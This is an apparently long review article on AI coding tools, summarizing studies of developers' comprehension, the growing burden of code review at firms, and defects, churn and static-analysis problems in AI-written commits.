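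People who use AI to write code also feel less like its author. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered an average of 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for students who had worked without AI.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studied agents and also found higher productivity but poorer understanding. Agent users whose programs were shorter and had fewer comments understood them better. This supports the concern about code volume, although people who understand a problem well may simply end up with shorter programs.

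### Learning an unfamiliar library

A developer who doesn't understand one program can still study it later, but the loss is more serious if working with AI keeps her from learning the skills to do so. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while waiting for something, such as a reply from another computer.

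In a study published by Anthropic, engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with the Python library Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could supply the correct code at any time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about in advance. Engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

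The engineers without AI ran into more errors, including some from misunderstanding Trio. Anthropic suggests that they learned to debug by working through these errors on their own.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how the engineers used the assistant. Four who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so differences in curiosity or ability may explain some of the gap in scores.

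The quiz came immediately after the task, so the study can't show whether the gap would last or shrink as the engineers gained experience with Trio.

### Why checking depends on understanding

To find a fault by reading, a reviewer has to know what the code does and what it ought to do. For example, a customer in New Zealand might lose a day of a shop's return period because the shop's computers record purchases in another time zone. A reviewer who knows about the time zone difference may spot the problem in seconds. Someone new to the code sees an ordinary comparison of two dates and has to find out where the dates come from before he can suspect a fault. If he is in a hurry, he will probably trust the tests.

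Writing code is one way to learn where to look for faults. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers searched for faults that researchers had planted in programs. Five said that their own mistakes in an earlier programming task helped them see where to look. Ten admitted that they had checked their AI-generated code only superficially, including one who stopped once the tests passed.

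Passing tests is also poor evidence that the author understands the code. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), using Copilot to add to an existing program improved participants' performance on the task but not their understanding of the program. One participant, who had pasted in Copilot's first solution, passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

A code change's author is normally the first to check it and the person reviewers turn to with questions. Martin-Lopez and colleagues expect authors who don't know their code to struggle to defend their choices in review, which some reviewers already complain about, and to take longer to trace a failure. None of these experiments timed a code review, so it is unknown how much slower and less reliable review becomes.

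### How both findings can be true

The experiments all show that AI can help people finish more code, except perhaps when they are learning something new. None of the experiments that tested understanding found that AI improved it on average. This seems at first to conflict with the finding that AI-assisted code was no harder to change.

People can change code without understanding much of it. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that participants may find shortcuts that let them complete a task this way. A developer could often add a cost filter to RecipeFinder by copying the pattern of the existing time filter and running the acceptance tests. Deeper understanding matters more when a change affects many parts of a system, or when something fails and nobody knows where to look for the cause.

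AI does not necessarily replace thinking. Anderson (2026), in *ChatGPT*, observed ten advanced students extending a sizable program, five with AI and five without. The students with AI handed some of the work to it, but every kind of problem-solving behaviour appeared in both groups. The study shows that these behaviours can persist when students use AI, but it is too small to show how often they do.

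Martin-Lopez and colleagues, like Shen and Tamkin, tested the people who had just done the work. Borg and colleagues tested people who were new to the code, whether or not its author had used AI. Their trial could detect badly written code, but not whether using AI had left the author knowing the code less well. That knowledge matters in a real team, where the author often stays for years, reviews other people's changes to the code and is called on when it breaks.

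## Company and GitHub records of code review under AI

The trials and experiments so far followed individual developers for hours or months and included little data on the colleagues who reviewed their work. GitHub and company databases also cover those colleagues, recording when a developer opened each pull request, who reviewed it, how many comments the reviewers wrote and when someone merged it. Researchers can use these records to see how review changes when a whole organization adopts AI. But companies and developers choose when to adopt AI, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

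### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. Suppose developers at company A open an average of 20 pull requests a month, and developers at company B open 18. Company A then buys a coding agent, and a few months later the averages are 29 and 21. Company A's rise of 9 overstates the agent's effect, because company B's average rose by 3 without one. Comparing the two companies afterwards also misleads, since company A was already ahead by 2. The difference-in-differences estimate is 9 − 3 = 6 extra pull requests a month, or 30% of company A's original 20.

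This estimate is correct only if company A would also have gained 3 without the agent, an assumption called parallel trends. If company A bought the agent because it was about to start a large project, the estimate of the agent's effect includes the project's pull requests. Researchers usually check that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. This makes the assumption more believable, but it can't rule out some other change that began in the same month.

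When companies adopt AI at different times, the design is called staggered, and companies that have not adopted yet can serve as the comparison for those that have. Early adopters make a poor comparison for late ones because their output may still be rising due to AI, and subtracting that rise hides part of AI's effect on the late adopters.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They identified GitHub Copilot users from Microsoft's confidential records and users of other tools from traces in public projects, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

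Other developers active at the same time might have been using AI privately, so the researchers took their comparison group from the year before. They matched each adopter with someone who had a similar number of commits over the previous weeks and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. The second condition matters because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two products unrelated to AI and found very small effects.

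Agents that work beside the developer raised the number of lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Autocomplete led to smaller increases, which also shrank from lines (228%) to commits (36%) to releases (10%). With all generations of tools combined, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases. The figure for releases excludes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software directly.

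To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of layers, from lines of code up to releases. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with new work, such as reviewing, designing and coordinating. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily that output and the new work can replace each other. If it is very high, extra code can make up for a shortage of reviewing. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so extra code is useless without extra reviewing. The results fit an elasticity of about 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

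Suppose the layer below produces A times as much as before, and human effort stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, the model multiplies output by

(θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output would rise if the layer below supplied 1% more. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply raises it hardly any further. With an elasticity of 1, twice as much code would raise output by 41% and ten times as much by 216%. So at 0.25, most of the benefit of cheap code comes with the first doubling, and after that only more human effort helps. Some of the gain is lost again at every layer on the way to a release.

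The value of 0.25 summarizes how the gains shrink but does not measure code review in particular. The study didn't time any reviews, and the human effort in the model also includes deciding what to build and when to release it. The model holds that effort fixed, although developers who save time writing code could spend it checking code. The median adopter of an agent made three or fewer public commits a week, so many adopters were probably working on small projects where nobody else reviews the code.

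The percentages are averages of each developer's change relative to their own earlier output, so they can differ widely from the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another goes from 50 to 55, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 12% more commits. Releases are so rare that the researchers could measure them only for developers who had made one shortly before adopting AI, which was 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code users. The 741% and the 20% therefore describe partly different groups.

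Records from app stores suggest that the decline continues after release. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, but new apps as a group did not attract more use in their first three months in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the study has no direct measure of software quality.

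### Slower review at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton observed code review directly, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software lets firms track their engineering teams' activity. The software combines code records with calendars and with Jira, a program for assigning tasks and marking them as resolved. A task counts as resolved once the code is in use, so resolved tasks are closer to finished software than pull requests are.

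Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. A firm usually has to run security checks, get legal approval and try out a tool before buying it. They argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast the firm is growing, which would make the adoption date nearly as good as random. This is plausible for a delay of a few weeks in the legal department, but less so if well-organized firms both buy sooner and improve faster for other reasons.

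The study has grown with each version. An early one covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies and found no significant increase in features shipped. The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with records up to August 2026. The developer Chris Woodruff summarized it in a blog post, Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, which gives these changes after a firm adopted coding agents:

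| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 35.7% more |
| Resolved Jira tasks | 13.7% more (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | 56.1% longer |
| Comments per change | 38.6% more |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each became almost 60% longer. In the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision after agents arrived. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review became the bottleneck. They estimate that firms put 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into reviewing. The August version found no significant change in employment, so the extra reviewing probably came from existing staff.

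Hiring might not have helped. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms picked reviewers at random. A firm can't quickly hire more people who know a particular part of its system. If developers who use AI learn less about their own code, as the experiments on understanding suggest, the number of such people may also grow more slowly than the amount of code.

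Two days before his post, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the increased volume of code by approving it with little real review, and that what they ship breaks more often. After reading the study, he withdrew both claims. He now sees the gap between the 35.7% increase in pull requests and the 13.7% increase in resolved tasks as evidence that reviewers are catching poor work and sending it back.

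The increase in revisions supports him, but the gap has other possible causes. Developers may split a task into more pull requests, tidy up code that no task mentions, or produce good changes that sit in the queue. The August version rules out larger tasks as another cause. It used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that tasks had grown.

The estimate for finished work is also unstable. In August, the data ruled out an increase in resolved tasks of more than 12%, but the best estimate in November was 13.7%. The later version covers five more months, when agents were better, and a different set of firms. Either could explain the change, but a firm should not plan around any one of these numbers. Nor should it plan around the study's five-year simulation, in which software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace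 and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. The simulation shows how much the model's results depend on the pace of review, but it does not predict whether review will speed up.

The study estimates the average effect of a firm's decision to adopt agents. It doesn't show what happens to a developer who uses one all day, because a firm counts as an adopter even if half its engineers ignore the tool. An average can also hide firms whose reviewers gave up. On quality, Woodruff notes that the study has no data on outages, and that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. One of 21 engineers the researchers interviewed did mention outages from AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior colleague to approve such code.

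### One company told to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows a single company much more closely, an unnamed mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. It gave researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

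The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

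| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares can be misleading because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. On that scale, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer gave about three commented reviews a month throughout, and took on the extra work mostly by approving about twice as many changes without comment.

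Review also became slower where people still did it. The researchers compared AI-labelled pull requests with others that the same developer opened in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled requests waited about 15% longer for a first human response, and the time from that response to the end of the review was 20% longer. They received 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The researchers interpret this as reviewers engaging more with these changes without asking for more rework. Developers may use AI for changes that are harder in ways that size does not capture, so the label itself may not be the cause.

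Before volume rose sharply, nine in ten merged pull requests with a substantive review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. This time limit peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. So the company sped up by sending fewer changes through careful human review, which remained slower than before.

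#### How much of the increase came from AI

The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences to estimate how much AI contributed to the extra pull requests. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. Their main estimate is that developers at the April 2026 level of use opened 46% more pull requests because of AI, compared with a doubling in the raw numbers. The rest of the increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in those months.

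Even the 46% is uncertain. When the researchers estimated a single average effect of adoption, the result ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and it was not clearly different from zero under the two strictest methods. Under those methods, any rise shared by adopters and later adopters is attributed to the passage of time, so they probably understate an effect that grows with use. The comparison group was also flawed, because 36 of the 113 developers who had supposedly never used AI had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. The study also can't separate the benefit of practice from that of better AI models. When the researchers added a fictitious model release in August 2025 to their equation, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

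The records show little sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target for pull requests. The share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, and output hardly changed when the chief technology officer sent the email. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. But AI-written code can be wordy, and the researchers could not measure how much the extra lines accomplished.

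#### Quality after less human review

If careful review had been stopping many faults, faults should have increased after it became rarer. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because customers are affected by the number of faults, and a flat share of a fast-growing total still means more reverts. At the April 2026 level of AI use, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times as high as without AI, while the number of all pull requests was 1.8 times as high.

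Bug fixes grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier level. Some may have repaired new AI-written code, but AI may also have helped developers fix old bugs that nobody had found time for. To distinguish these, the researchers checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-labelled change. Developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The method would miss a fix by a colleague, a fault in another repository, or anything that took more than two weeks to surface.

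The researchers interpret these findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out slower damage. Their data do not include outages or any measure of how hard the code is to maintain. The study also cannot show what caused human review to decline, because the review figures cover only one company over time, with no similar company for comparison.

### Review in open-source projects

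Volunteers run many open-source projects and can't reassign staff to review. The doubling-mandate paper cites two studies of how AI affects such projects. Xu and colleagues found that the extra code produced with AI leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Song and colleagues, who studied GitHub Copilot in collaborative projects, found that coordination, which is part of fitting a contribution into shared code, took more effort. In both cases, the extra work may fall on someone other than the person who benefits from writing code faster.

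*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review. Automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does take place. The people involved are often directing the agent that wrote the code instead of checking it independently.

A count of unreviewed pull requests combines cases with different consequences, and not all of them slipped past a reviewer. Someone who works alone may ask an agent for a change, try it out and merge it with no colleague to review it, which puts unreviewed code into use. Other pull requests may lie unread in a busy project's queue, wasting little except the contributor's time.

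People seem to work harder at reviewing AI-generated code when they do review it. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. Similarly, at the company with the doubling mandate, many changes got little human attention, and those that got it took longer. Neither result shows that AI code needs more discussion than human code of the same difficulty, since maintainers may skip the easy changes and comment only on the hard ones.

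Open-source projects can also protect reviewers by turning contributions away. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without the growth in AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may have received worse submissions or become less willing to accept code from people they don't know. A company is less free to turn work away because its own employees submit the code.

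### Why review got slower in one dataset and thinner in another

At the 655 firms, reviewers took longer and wrote more comments, but at the company with the doubling mandate, the share of changes with any human comment fell by almost half. Woodruff took the first result as proof that reviewers respond to AI by reading more carefully. The second looks more like the rubber-stamping he had originally described.

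The two studies partly disagree because they emphasize different measures. Chen and Stratton's main results concern review time and the number of comments, while the most striking results from the single company concern how many changes get a human review at all. Both can change at once, as the single company also had longer reviews and more comments on AI-labelled changes. Its average number of human comments per pull request rose after the mandate, although fewer pull requests received a substantive review. Someone looking only at the company's review times and comment counts in 2025 might have concluded that review had become slower and more thorough.

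Time and comments are also rough measures of care. Time to approval includes hours when the reviewer is asleep or busy with something else. If Chen and Stratton's estimates of labour and pull requests both refer to firm totals, reviewing took 43.4% more labour for 35.7% more changes, or only about 6% more work per change. That is far less than the nearly 60% increase in how long a review took. Reviewers were probably handling more changes at once, and much of the extra time was delay.

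The number of comments may have grown for reasons other than closer reading. Developers often give an agent its next instruction by commenting on the pull request, and Duma and colleagues found that much human activity on agents' work consists of such instructions. Bots also wrote about half of all comments at the single company, though the researchers excluded these from the counts of human comments. Among the 655 firms, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools. People still wrote most of the comments there, but that would be true even if bots had written the entire 38.6% increase. The rise in changes sent back for revision is better evidence of scrutiny, because somebody had to ask for something different.

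The organizations also faced very different amounts of extra work. In the simple queue model described earlier, a 36% increase in load made review of each change take six times as long. The 655 firms had almost exactly that increase in pull requests, but approval took only 56% longer. They may have started with more spare capacity than the model assumed, and they also moved people from coding to reviewing. The single company's volume tripled, while its reviewers increased only about as fast as its developers, so it had no obvious way to read everything as carefully as before. Sorting the 655 firms by growth in volume would test whether human review became rarer where volume grew most.

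The target may have contributed too. Counting merged pull requests rewards quick approvals but not objections that take a day to resolve. The study's checks on small pull requests and working hours show that authors did not simply game the target, but they don't test whether reviewers became more lenient. Everyone at the company faced the same target, so it has no internal comparison group. To isolate the target's effect, researchers would need companies whose output grew equally fast without one.

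Permission to merge without human review fits the timing better. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, and waiting times for the slowest changes fell in early 2026 as human review became rarer. Having an AI reviewer doesn't by itself displace human review, since most of the 655 firms had one and people still did most of their reviewing. But managers may have granted the permission because the queue had become intolerable, in which case the underlying cause was the volume of code. Automated review also covered more changes than human review within months of the mandate, while the queues were still growing.

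Differences in measures and volume probably account for most of the disagreement, and the single company probably coped through automatic approval. The evidence for the target is weaker. Neither study found a clear rise in reported bugs or reverts, so much of the lost reviewing may have caught little, or AI reviewers may have caught the same problems instead. Faults that take months to appear would not show up in these figures.

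Managers cannot tell from approval times alone how their reviewers are coping. Woodruff points out that approval gets faster whether a company gives reviewers smaller changes and better tools or lets one AI model approve another's work. The doubling-mandate study recommends that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. At the company it studied, about four in five pull requests received no written comment from a human reviewer, and these counted the same as the rest in the number of merged pull requests.

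## Code records on defects and upkeep after merging

Bug reports and reverts stayed flat in the company studies, but those figures would miss faults that take months to appear. A repository records what happens to code over those months, so researchers can check how often developers repaired it, rewrote it or left its problems in place.

### What each measure can detect

Researchers count reverts, follow-up fixes and rewritten lines (churn) in later changes to the code. They also measure the code itself with static-analysis tools such as SonarQube, which examine code without running it. These tools warn about patterns that often cause trouble, such as unused variables. They can also count repeated blocks and calculate a complexity score, which is higher for code with many nested conditions and loops.

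| Measure | When it can register a problem | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | When somebody notices a fault and undoes the whole change | Faults that developers repair with a new change |
| Follow-up fixes | When somebody repairs the fault, which may take years | Unnoticed faults, and repairs with vague descriptions |
| Rewritten lines | At the first later edit, often within days | The reason for the edit, and faulty lines that nobody touches |
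| Duplication | On merging | Short repeats, such as the number 30 in four files |
| Complexity scores | On merging | Simple code that does the wrong thing |
| Static-analysis warnings | On merging or earlier | Misunderstood requirements, such as a return period that ends a day early |

Reverts and fixes reflect real work, but they happen only after somebody notices a problem. Duplication, complexity and warnings can be measured immediately, although they describe features of code that may never cause trouble.

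### A fault that lasted 42 days

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, traced a fault in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting text from websites.

- **Day 0.** The coding agent Devin commits a change to a Python function. The function now passes on a value called `cache`, which it never defines. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the rest of the program still works. Anyone who calls this function gets an error.
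- **Day 14.** Nobody has undone the commit, so a count of reverts within two weeks treats it as sound.
- **Day 42.** A maintainer removes the undefined value in a new commit. Its title mentions naming errors but not a revert, so a search for reverts would miss it however long the window.

The title of Devin's commit contained the word "revert" because its purpose was to undo an earlier mistake. A search for that word would therefore have recorded a revert on the day the fault was introduced and missed the later repair. The repository also shows when the maintainer repaired the fault but not when users first ran into it, which may have been weeks earlier.

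A two-week window misses most later changes to code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked code that people and agents had added to 215 projects. Developers had changed 9.6% of the human-written lines within 14 days of merging, and 34.5% by the end of the study, at least five months after merging. Most of those changes were not repairs.

The delay between merging and reverting also makes revert rates look too low when output is growing. Suppose developers revert 5% of changes, always two months after merging. A company that merges 100 changes in January and 200 in March will record 5 reverts in March, or 2.5% of that month's changes. This also weakens the evidence from the company with the doubling mandate, where the share of reverts stayed flat while output tripled.

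*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts of 26,283 pull requests in the 90 days after merging. It found reverts for 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too close to the human rate to tell apart.

These rates are rough. Kraishan looked for revert-like messages on later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so he may have counted reverts of other people's changes to that file. He acknowledges that this method misses silent rewrites. Developers also choose which agent gets each task, so Codex may have been given easier ones.

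### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects instead of single changes. Developers who use the Cursor code editor can store instructions for its AI in a configuration file. The researchers searched GitHub for these files and used the date of the first commit that touched one as the date of adoption. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 and had at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

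To find similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, the researchers fitted a model for each of the main months of adoption. The model estimated a project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age and past activity, including each of the previous six months separately. Monthly figures help because two projects with the same number of pull requests may differ in whether their activity is rising or falling. The researchers then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had a similar estimated chance and the same main programming language. The comparison group had 1,380 projects, fewer than three per adopter, because many adopters shared a match.

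The comparison projects were an imperfect match for the adopters. Before adoption, the adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests and the comparison projects averaged 266, although a few very large projects account for much of the gap. He et al. therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed over time, with data up to August 2025.

The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, adopters added about 3.8 times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. In the second month, they made 14.5% more commits, but after that neither measure was significantly higher than expected. Averaged over the period after adoption, they added 29% more lines but made hardly any more commits.

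The extra warnings and complexity lasted. SonarQube's warnings rose by an average of 30% and its complexity score by 42%, while duplication did not change significantly. Much of the increase came from having more code. In a second model that controlled for the codebase's size and recent history, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%.

#### How complexity affected later speed

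The researchers also estimated how complexity in one month affects the number of lines added in the next. They used values from two or three months earlier to reduce the risk of mistaking effect for cause. With everything else held constant, they found that

lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.718)

Doubling the complexity therefore multiplies the lines added the next month by 2^(−0.718), or about 0.61, a fall of 39%. (The paper's text gives a fall of 64.5%, which does not follow from its published coefficient.) The 42% rise in complexity among adopters would reduce the lines added by about 22%.

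That is a substantial loss, but far too small to cancel the gain from Cursor. He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel it. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects did continue to add more lines in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. This fits the explanation, but developers may also edit those files more in busy months.

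Lines added is also a crude measure of speed. A team that spends a month simplifying its code will add few lines, and teams have more reason to simplify when their code is more complex. Part of the estimated slowdown could therefore be useful maintenance.

#### How firm the findings are

All three statistical methods that He and colleagues tried found that projects added more lines of code after adoption, but the methods gave different results on quality. The main method and an older one both found clear increases in warnings and complexity. The third, which estimated the effect separately for each month's adopters, found 10% fewer warnings and 4% less complexity, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The researchers think this method had too little data, because many of the monthly groups contained fewer than 100 projects. They advise caution about the quality results, so the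 evidence is stronger for a burst of output than for lasting harm to quality.

The study estimates what changed when a project added Cursor to its existing practices, not how AI-written code compares with human-written code. Developers in both groups could use Copilot or ChatGPT, and 382 of the adopting projects contained files suggesting they used other AI tools.

### Problems that AI-written commits left behind

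Liu and colleagues identified individual AI-written commits by searching commit records for explicit traces, such as a bot's account name, an AI company's email address or a line that names an AI tool as co-author. They collected 302,579 commits by five tools in 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 commits and confirmed the AI tool's involvement in 99. They could not check the last one because its project had disappeared.

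For each commit, the researchers ran static-analysis tools on the code from before and after. They counted a problem as new only if it was absent before and was on a line the commit changed. Otherwise, they might have blamed a commit for an old problem that it had only moved further down a file.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, with rates ranging from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to understand or change without necessarily breaking it. The most common smell was code that catches every kind of error at once, which can hide failures. Another 6.0% of the problems were correctness problems, and 4.7% were insecure patterns.

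The AI tools' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

The researchers then looked for each problem in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 they could trace, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. The share remaining was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the older ones would remain. This suggests that developers remove most problems early and seldom return to the rest, although the older and newer problems came from different mixes of tools and projects.

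How long these problems lasted varied widely. A maintainer of Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, removed an unused variable the next day. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the resulting error remained for three weeks. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, so the program could wait forever for a reply. The request was still in the latest version when the researchers checked.

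The totals include some errors. In a hand-checked sample, 86% of the reported problems were real, and in 85% of cases the researchers' method had correctly determined whether a problem remained. The method also counted a problem as gone if somebody had deleted the whole file.

The study's most important limit is that it does not compare AI-written code with human-written code. Developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so Liu and colleagues could not assemble a reliable set of purely human commits. They also cite earlier research that found code smells in human-written code lasted a long time. The 22.7% figure therefore shows that problems in AI-written code persist, but not that they persist longer than problems in human-written code.

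### How soon developers change agent-written code

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) compared commits by five agents with commits by people. They took 1,560 commits from each agent and 1,560 from people, all from merged pull requests, and checked whether the added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks.

In nearly half of human commits, every added line survived the first three days. Code from all five agents survived less well at each interval, but the differences were small. At the largest difference, a randomly chosen human commit was more durable than a randomly chosen agent commit 14 percentage points more often than the reverse. Agents' code was also rewritten and deleted more, mostly within the first few days.

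Some of this rewriting may not be upkeep. Popescu and colleagues usually tracked code from the first commit in a pull request, so that they could study the agent's work before anyone reviewed it. Ordinary revisions during review could therefore count against the agent. An agent may also be continuing the same job. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin later modified its own merged code, and in 14 of them the change was part of the original task or the next in a series of similar tasks.

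The projects differed too. Agents do much of their work in small personal projects, where people may rewrite code more freely. Popescu and colleagues balanced their sample by popularity but did not compare agents and people within the same project. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data and found that 81.8% of Claude Code's lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 91.7% of people's and 96.1% of Copilot's. When they compared code within the same projects, only Copilot's differed significantly from people's, and it lasted longer.

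Rahman and colleagues also showed how easily such results change. They ran 88 analyses of the same data, half on Devin and half on agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot. In 42 of the 44 estimates for the supervised agents, agent code lasted longer than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the method, because a single pull request contained 41.7% of all its lines and developers rarely changed them. Devin's code was 10% less likely than human code to change at any given time when every line counted equally, but 19% more likely when every pull request did. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for similarities among lines in the same project.

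#### Whether the changes are repairs

Developers change code to add features as well as to fix defects, so the reason for a change matters when judging the original work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the commits that later changed them. Developers changed agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for the agents' lines.

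They also found that the maintenance burden of agent-written code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of a project's changes merged without review. This association may not be causal, because projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. But it is some of the only direct evidence that faults not caught in review have to be repaired later.

The finding about repairs depends on how researchers identify them. Xia and Miller relied mainly on words in commit messages and used a language model for unclear cases. Word searches can misclassify commits, since developers put "fix" in the titles of commits that only tidy up code. Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their data and found 32% fewer corrective changes to agent-written code with one classifier and 37% more with another, though neither result was statistically significant. After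 they corrected for classification errors, repairs made up about a quarter of the commits that modified agent-written code, and about the same share for human-written code.

People do most of the upkeep of agent-written code, whatever the purpose of the change. In the same data, they made 87.7% of the commits that modified this code.

### GitClear's figures on copied code

Journalists and researchers often cite GitClear for the claim that AI makes code more repetitive. GitClear sells software that measures developers' output and code quality, so it benefits when managers worry about either. Its *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million changed lines, including some from projects owned by Google, Microsoft and Meta. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that copied lines rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025. Moved lines, which GitClear treats as a sign that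 developers are reorganizing code for reuse, fell from 25% to less than 10%.

These figures cover all code, whether people or AI wrote it. GitClear took each year's level of AI adoption from Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys, according to its slides *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (LeadDev, 2025), and had not identified which lines came from AI. Copying and AI use rose over the same years, but other changes in software development might also explain the rise in copying. He et al., who had a comparison group, found no significant increase in duplication, although SonarQube, which they used to measure it, usually counts only repeats of at least ten statements or 100 small units of code.

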